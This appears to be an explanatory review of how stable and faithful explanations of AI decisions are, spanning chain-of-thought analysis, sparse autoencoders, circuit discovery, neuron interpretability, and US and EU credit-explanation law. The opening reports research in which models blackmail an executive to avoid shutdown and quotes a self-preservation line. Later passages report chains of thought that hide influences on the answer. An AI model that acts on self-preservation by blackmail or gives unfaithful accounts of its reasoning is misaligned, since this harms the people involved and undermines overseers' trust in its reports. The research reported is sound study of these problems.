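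They tested this on a scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Statements that seem to state the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", appeared in some chains. They stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and their divergence was only 0.001–0.003. In Alice's example, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change of about three percentage points in her risk of refusal. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

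A reader of one chain could therefore have named the wrong cause. The result covers only one scenario, though, and Macar and colleagues caution that it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The method measures the effect of written sentences, so it could miss something inside the network that influences the decision without appearing in the text.

How researchers change a chain also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon contradicted them. Researchers who edit the reasoning by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

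### Reasons that change between runs

Asking a model to explain itself doesn't always make its answers more consistent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models to give the probability that words like "possible" express. Asking for an explanation usually reduced the variation between runs, but for some words it introduced new misunderstandings. In several runs, one model instead estimated the probability that the prompt was natural language. Its explanations showed that its answers varied because it interpreted the same instruction in incompatible ways.

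Explanations may also vary more than descriptions. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model the same research paper and 44 questions eight times. The similarity between runs averaged 0.664 overall and 0.750 for questions that asked only for descriptions, such as which data the paper used. Answers that required explanation varied more. However, the model was explaining someone else's work, and two answers can give the same reason in different words.

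As with retrained models, explanations of different runs can differ and still be accurate, since Alice's savings may decide one run and her debts another. Feature attributions can also differ between runs, because the importance of a word in her application depends on the text the model has already written. To describe the model's general behaviour, the lender could report that savings were decisive in, say, 60% of runs and debts in 40%. More runs would make these figures more precise.

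### Influences that no run mentions

More runs don't help when the model regularly leaves out something that influenced its answer. Macar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that chains of thought can omit information that affected the answer. In a typical test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model then chooses B more often, even when its chain of thought never mentions the professor.

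Macar and colleagues studied how the hint works using 40 questions on which it raised the chance of the hinted wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they took a chain that gave this answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

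They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. On this view, the written reasoning helps produce the answer, but the hint biases that reasoning. The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the selected chains ended in the hinted answer. Copying more of any chain would probably make its final answer more likely, with or without a hint.

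In their test on job applications, they gave Qwen3-8B the same CVs under names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. Chains of thought in such tests almost never mention ethnicity or gender. Yet the name affected which sentences appeared, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified, and these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That estimate may be too high, because the regression behind it could also count sentences written after the model had in effect decided. Still, the result suggests that a stated reason can be a real cause of a rejection without showing why the model raised it for that candidate.

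Suppose Alice's postcode raises her risk of refusal from 40% to 70%, but the model never mentions it. A thousand runs on her application would give precise estimates of how often the model cites her savings and debts, and zero for the postcode. To find the omission, the lender has to think of testing the postcode, then change it and compare the refusal rates. With 100 runs for each version, the 30-point difference would have a standard error of about seven points, so the effect would be clear.

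Newer models may still make such systematic errors. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 report how unpleasant they found their situation. After they used a tool that changed the wording of the context but not their state, all four reported less unpleasantness. The average for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.00 to 2.55 by the next step. Because all four averages fell, chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

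Even an explanation that passes every such test may not describe how the model reached its answer, and checking whether it does requires looking inside the network. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that a model can behave exactly as its stated reasons predict while using a different process internally.

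## Features and circuits found inside neural networks

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings by looking for the concepts it represents and the components that carry out a task. A network's basic units, its *neurons*, long seemed unsuitable for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, with its own random seed, to find clearer units.

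### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites this list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. The common TopK version works like this:

1. An encoder multiplies the activations $x$ by a matrix, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score.
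2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's *direction*, a list of numbers as long as $x$, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat x$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ as small as possible.

Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. The language model stays fixed, but the autoencoder starts from random weights, and its training can reach many different solutions.

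Suppose the activations form only three patterns, A, B and C, which are equally common, equally strong and at right angles to each other. The dictionary has room for two features, and only one can be active at a time. By symmetry, the dictionaries {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} have the same error, and any two of them share one feature. A dictionary with C and an even blend of A and B has the same total error, because it reconstructs C perfectly and leaves half the squared error on each of A and B. So a feature that appears in only one run may be a real pattern that didn't fit in the other run's dictionary, or a blend of unrelated patterns.

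### Same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers used a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, to match features one-to-one between the two dictionaries, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) in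 both.

By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries generally agreed less, while longer training improved agreement.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so some features might appear in only one run no matter how many seeds are tried.

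These results matter for safety checks. An auditor might search a dictionary for features related to deception and find none. Training the dictionary with another seed could have produced such a feature, so its absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

Training every autoencoder from the same seed can hide how much their features depend on that seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's makers that all of its autoencoders had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

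### Are the unmatched features false?

Many unmatched features seem to represent something real. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature, then scored how well the description identified passages that activated the feature. Features found with more seeds scored higher on average, but some unmatched features also scored well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

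This supports the reply that each dictionary is a valid selection from a larger set. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Keeping only the features that appear across several seeds would make the list more repeatable but would leave out valid ones like the country names.

Another reply is that the runs may describe the same space using different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and that the spaces these features span recur from run to run. On this view, the space is a fact about the model, but the individual features within it are partly arbitrary.

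A low reconstruction error doesn't show whether the features would recur in another run. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features. In the three-pattern example, the best solutions contain different features, so more data would not help.

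### What stability costs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made the features of image models more stable by restricting their directions. They first grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters. Each feature then had to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction, so it couldn't point in a direction unrelated to the data.

The table gives their results for DINOv2, an image model. Stability is the average cosine between matched features over four runs, and $R^2$ is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The L1 autoencoder is an older design that penalizes total activity instead of fixing the number of active features. The two matrix methods are older alternatives to autoencoders.

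| Method | Stability | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| L1 autoencoder | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF (matrix method) | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex-NMF (matrix method) | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Archetypal autoencoder with correction | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The older methods lost much more $R^2$ in exchange for stability than the archetypal version, which lost only about 0.2 percentage points. The archetypal version also did better on a test with known answers, in which Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own feature. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with 81% for the TopK version. This is better evidence than repeatability alone, although the image model might not represent those objects as separate concepts.

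Part of the gain may come from how the features are initialised. In the published pseudocode, they start as a fixed selection of the cluster centres instead of random directions. If every run uses the same centres, this is partly like fixing the seed. The results cover only image models, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for the language models that Paulo and Belrose studied.

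### Searching for a circuit

Features describe what a network represents at one point. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that features don't show how the network's parts work together across layers. To explain this, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that carries out a particular task.

One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. To find out whether a connection $e$ matters, researchers also run the model on a corrupted sentence, for example one with the year 1701. They then run it on the original sentence again, but replace the value passing through $e$ with its value from the corrupted run. The connection's score is the change in the output:

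$$S(e)=Y\bigl(x,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,M_e(x)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted one, $M_e$ the value passing through the connection, and $Y$ a measure of the output, such as the probability of a correct year. Finally, they average the scores over many sentences and keep the connections with the largest effects.

Testing every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so researchers often use gradients instead. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) multiplies the change in a connection's value by the gradient of the output. This can fail when the gradient changes between the old value and the new one. If the value rises from −0.1 to 0.3 and passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the output rises by 0.3. But the gradient at −0.1 is zero, so EAP predicts no change. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient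 over several points between the original and corrupted runs. In this example, the gradient is 1 for three quarters of the distance, so EAP-IG correctly predicts a change of $0.75\times0.4=0.3$.

### How much circuits vary

The choice of example sentences adds randomness even when the model and the search procedure stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured its effect on EAP-IG with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The three tasks were the one with years, matching a verb to its subject, and working out which person in a story receives something. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original at random, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again in each.

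Circuits found on resampled versions of the dataset had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 25 connections each would share about 18. Similarity was higher with newly generated examples (about 0.79) and with reworded prompts (0.80). A resampled dataset should vary about as much by chance as a new one of the same size, but the new examples produced more similar circuits, so the 0.561 figure may overstate how much two independent studies would disagree.

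The resampled circuits were also not very faithful. On average, their answers differed from the full model's on 44% of examples.

A connection's effect varies from one sentence to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their mean, and the standard deviation of the EAP scores often exceeded their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 sentences has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough to move a borderline connection in or out of the circuit. Averaging over more sentences would reduce this error.

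They wouldn't remove the disagreement between different settings. On the task with years, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 connections in the Llama model trained to follow instructions. Another version, which averaged scores and replaced values differently, found a circuit of ten. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard similarity of 0.086), yet they matched the full model's answers 81% and 80% of the time.

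Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since it could come from too few examples or from the gradient approximation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed both of those sources of error in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by using networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then tested every possible circuit in it.

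Of these circuits, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each also had many possible interpretations, because XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". On average, a circuit's neurons fitted about 536 interpretations, making more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. The number grew with network size, to a median of 910,000 for hidden layers of five neurons. It fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, perhaps because fewer neurons were then available to duplicate the same computation.

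This ambiguity didn't come from random sampling, so more computation can't remove it. The test checks whether a circuit can do the task alone, and several parts of a network may pass even if the full network combines them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. They also discuss whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation that correctly predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it can be useful even if other explanations do the same.

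There is some evidence that different circuits in language models describe the same underlying process. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a task in which the model repeats a sequence it has already seen. The circuits differed between common and rare words, and between repeated searches on words of similar frequency. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

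As a check, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests did detect the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

That advice could mislead if the model handles some examples differently from others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of a task sometimes shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's examples. It therefore groups examples that the model seems to process alike, then searches for a circuit in each group. Some of the variation between sentences may be a real property of the model, and averaging over all of them would hide it.

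### Returning to individual neurons

Neurons avoid the seed problem of sparse autoencoders because they are part of the model, so there is no second network to train. Two researchers who examine the same neuron in the same model are studying the same object. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons.

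The idea drew wider attention that October, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as a single function.

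In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron that responds to unrelated subjects may add the same thing each time. For example, one neuron promoted the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

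A fixed set of neurons still needs labels, and these can vary or be wrong. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. A second model could use a description to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is probably an easy test, because few random passages come close to a neuron's subject. Since language models write the labels, another run could also word them differently or emphasize something else.

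Neurons may also be less useful for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Retraining the model itself would also produce a new set of neurons to interpret.

A full explanation could also be too long to read. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and counted the neurons each model still needed per token. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000.

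If such a model refused Alice a loan, an analyst would have to pick out a few neurons from thousands. For her application alone, the analyst could calculate the exact effect of changing each neuron, without sampling any examples. But each effect would be relative to an alternative application the analyst chose, much as SHAP's attributions depend on the background data.

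## United States law: the reasons for refusing credit

If a lender in the United States refused Alice her loan, it would have to tell her why. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a federal law against discrimination in lending. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, anyone who suffers an "adverse action" has a right to a statement of the specific reasons for it. Adverse actions include refusing credit, revoking it and changing the terms of an existing arrangement.

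Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind the duty. Lenders who must explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know where they fell short can improve their position or correct an error. A false reason defeats both purposes. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that gives examples of useful reasons, such as a recent change of job or too much existing debt.

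### What the notice must contain

The CFPB (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) sets out the details in Regulation B, which it issues under the Act. Under section 1002.9, published with its official comments as the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Any reasons it gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell Alice that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that the lender followed its internal policy.

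The official comments, also published separately as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, add several rules:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may list only factors which that system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The example in the comments is the age of a car.
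- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.

Shanklin and colleagues read these rules as requiring faithfulness to the model. The regulation doesn't use that word, but another of the comments supports their reading. A separate law requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the key factors behind the score. Listing those factors doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the score and not necessarily the lender's decision. They could be faithful to the credit bureau's model and still not be the lender's reasons for refusing credit.

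A notice also doesn't have to rank its reasons or put numbers on them, so two runs of an explainer that list the same three factors in a different order lead to equally good notices. The legal problem arises when the runs list different factors.

### Two approved ways of choosing reasons

The comments describe two acceptable methods for a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the second uses the average for all applicants.

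The two methods can disagree. Suppose Alice's lender uses a simple scorecard with four factors and gives two reasons:

| Factor | Alice's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Checking account | 15 | 22 | 7 | 27 | 12 |
| Credit history | 12 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| Length of loan | 20 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 4 |

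Under the first method, the reasons are her savings and credit history, while under the second they are her checking account and savings. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give her different reasons. But each method gives the same result every time once the lender has calculated the averages, which it may do while developing the system.

Both methods are special cases of the Shapley value. On a scorecard, each factor adds its own points $s_i(x_i)$ to the total. With a set $B$ of $K$ reference applicants, the Shapley value of factor $i$ for Alice's shortfall is

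$$\frac1K\sum_{b\in B}s_i(b_i)-s_i(x_i),$$

which is the reference group's average points minus hers. SHAP therefore reproduces the first method exactly if the background data are all the applicants just above the pass mark, and the second if they are all applicants. A random sample of either group adds sampling error that the approved methods don't need to have.

Boosted trees and neural networks don't assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. A lender using such a model needs another method, and the comments accept any that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either of the two methods. They don't specify how similar the results must be, or how to compare them when the factors have no separate points.

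### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 revision

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex models that prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form if that didn't accurately describe the real one.

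The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. It gave general reasons in the Federal Register (2025): it wanted to keep guidance only where the guidance was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and guidance wasn't binding anyway. It didn't single out either circular as legally wrong, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

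The Act and the regulation stayed in force, and neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. The conclusion of the 2022 circular therefore still seems to follow from the text, although the bureau no longer has a current statement confirming it. Ignoring that conclusion may now be less risky because the bureau is enforcing less, but according to the notice, states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

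The April 2026 revision of Regulation B left the notification requirements in place, according to Shanklin and colleagues, and the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to notices. The revision removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect even if the lender did not intend it. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Another rule in May dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that small-business lenders must report, which is separate from what they must tell applicants.

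The April changes took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing and other groups have challenged them in federal court, and that written arguments are due to continue until January 2027. The challenge concerns discrimination, discouragement and special programmes, so it is unlikely to alter the duty to give reasons.

### Why exact explanations can still disagree

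Even a lender that removes all sampling error has to decide what makes an explanation accurate. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that has four features. Its score for the applicant is 20, and resetting one feature at a time to a baseline value lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each of which puts a different pair of features at the top:

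| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall in score if only these two are kept (lower is better) | Fall in score if these two are reset (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. A predicts every single change exactly. B names the pair that best preserves the score without the other features, and C names the pair whose removal lowers the score most. The example has no randomness, so more computation can't determine which explanation is best.

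Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose should guide these choices, and test this on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 for writing credit notices.

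This method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude fairly firmly that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal, because a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. An applicant also learns more about what she needs to change from a comparison with someone who narrowly passed than with someone who passed easily. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Their reasoning is a good argument for the first of the two approved methods, but such a reference can't be a legal requirement, because the comments equally accept a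 comparison with all applicants.

They leave open how to treat factors that act together. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it.

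Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, then correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. The approved methods don't help here, because the factors don't interact on a scorecard that assigns points to each one separately.

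### Exact reasons and the choice of reference

The procedure in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* removes one source of randomness by dividing the credit record into six groups: revolving credit (such as credit cards), late payments, the age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment loans and public records. An exact explanation of one refusal took 3,200 runs of the model, 64 for each of 50 reference applicants.

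In simulated credit data, the study took its references from applicants in a narrow band on the passing side of the cut-off. It chose 50 of them either at random or by taking those whose records the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant's. Switching from random selection to the most similar records changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

The most striking case was an applicant with a payment more than 90 days late who was using 53% of her revolving credit limit. The table shows how much each group raised her log-odds of default compared with the references:

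| Group | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, the random references used as much of their credit as she did, but only 54% of them had ever paid late, so her late payments accounted for most of the difference. All the similar references had paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so her use of revolving credit became the main reason. Both lists correctly describe the same model and application, and the study leaves the choice between them to the lender.

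With the random references, a notice with two reasons would name her late payments and the age of her credit file. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation included an artificial rule that made newer files less risky for people who used much of their available credit, so the model counted her long history against her. The notice could read "age of credit file", because the lender doesn't have to say whether the file was too old or too new. That reason would be faithful to the model, but it would probably mislead her into thinking her history was too short.

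Because the references are chosen at random, the first version also isn't fully repeatable, and some of the 32% may come from that random choice. A lender could avoid this by using everyone in the band. The largest band in the simulation contained 2,564 people, so using all of them would take about 164,000 runs of the model, or under two seconds at the speed assumed earlier for Alice's full calculation. In a smaller test on real credit records, the band held only 45 to 76 people. Using all of them would make the explanation repeatable, but the reasons could still depend on who happened to be in such a small group.

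Grouped reasons may also be too vague for a law that requires specific ones. If the leading group is revolving credit, the lender may need to analyze that group further before writing the notice.

### When a second run gives other reasons

The Act, Regulation B and the official comments do not mention explanations that vary at random. Shanklin and colleagues cite no ruling by a court or regulator on the question, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* relies only on the regulation and its comments. A lender therefore has to infer the answer from the general rules.

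Alice's two SHAP explanations had no reason in common. If the lender has settled on a method and a reference group, the exact calculation would give one set of principal reasons. Because the two lists don't overlap, at least one of the notices would leave out a principal reason, which the comments forbid. The incomplete notice could still meet the requirement to relate only to factors "actually scored", because the model may have scored every feature on both lists.

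A lender might reply that its explainer is "substantially similar" to an approved method because it agrees with that method in most cases. The comments don't rule this out, since they apply the phrase to a method's results in general. But the Act gives each applicant a right to reasons, and high average agreement doesn't make a particular applicant's notice accurate. The lender would have a stronger defence if it showed that sampling error was too small to change that applicant's reasons.

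For a rerun explainer, the lender can usually do this by drawing more samples or calculating the values exactly. If the third and fourth reasons are nearly tied, it can list both and stay within the four described as helpful in the comments. Fixing the seed would make the notice repeatable without making it complete. A lender that chose among seeds could also drop a reason that might have revealed discrimination.

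A lender could run a language model many times, average the reasons it gives, and still miss an influence that the model never mentions, such as Alice's postcode in the earlier example. If the postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, every notice would be incomplete, even if all the notices agreed. The comments on decisions by human judgment refer to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, so they offer little help with a model that writes its own account of the decision.

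### When the lender has retrained the model

The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually scored, so they have to come from the model that made the decision. The original notice is still correct even if a retrained model would have given Alice different reasons.

For the same reason, a lender might break the rules if it followed the suggestion of Caraker and colleagues and gave applicants the average explanation from many retrained models. The notice could then list a factor that the deployed model did not use, or omit one of the principal reasons for that model's decision.

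A lender that doesn't include reasons in its first notice must supply them within 30 days of a request, if the applicant asks within 60 days of the notice. It may have to explain a decision almost three months after announcing it, when another model may be in use. To give accurate reasons, it needs to have kept the old model and the reference data, or to have calculated and stored the reasons when it made the decision.

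How much the reasons change depends on how detailed they are. Brunet and colleagues found that changing only the seed often changed an individual's top three features. In the study with six groups, switching from one boosted-tree training program to either of two others left the leading reason the same for 94–97% of applicants. That comparison kept the references fixed, covered only the first reason and used simulated data. Under the new model, 13–22% of the references would no longer have passed, so a lender that also updated its references would probably see more changes.

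### When a random draw decides

A random draw within the decision is harder to fit into the rules, because the comments are written for refusals that come from a score, a person's judgment or an automatic ground such as bankruptcy. The closest case they cover is a lender that combines a score with human judgment. If an applicant's score falls in a "gray band" and a person then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. By analogy, if Alice's score put her in a lottery and she lost, the notice should give the factors that kept her from outright approval and mention the draw.

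The wording of the Act supports the same conclusion. It requires the reasons for the "action taken", which is the refusal itself. In the earlier example, Alice's income explains only her chance of refusal, so a notice that gave only her income would leave out the random draw.

A lender might reasonably object that a random draw isn't a "factor" in the applicant's record and gives her nothing to correct, but neither point shows that the lender may hide the draw. If the notice gave only her income as the reason, she might spend months trying to raise it when she could have applied again the next day with the same chance as before. A notice that mentioned only the draw would probably fail too, because it would omit the scored factors that put her at risk of refusal. It might also amount to no more than a reference to the lender's internal policy, which the regulation calls insufficient.

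The rules are easier to apply if the lender picks one of several models at random and records which one it used, because the factors actually scored are then the ones in that model. The text is unclear on whether the lender must also tell Alice that another model might have accepted her.

### Colorado

States can also impose duties. Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as first passed, covered lending and other important decisions. It required a company that used an AI system in refusing someone to give the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, and to let the person correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature has since amended the law, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027.

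The original wording required more than federal law, which lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. A lender that had to describe how its system contributed to a refusal could hardly leave out a random draw the system had made.

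## European law: the right to an explanation

In the European Union, a lender may have to explain how it reached a decision as well as which factors counted against the applicant. The duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

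Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which is less binding than the articles. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues found the question unsettled and expected the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) would have to answer it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU recognized "a genuine right to an explanation".

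### A refused phone contract

The case began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its method, and the company went to court, arguing that the method was a trade secret.

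The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the court found this too little to show how the company had arrived at her score. But when CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which also noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a perfectly precise explanation of the disclosed score would therefore not have explained the refusal.

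The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK needed to know:

- the personal data that went into each factor
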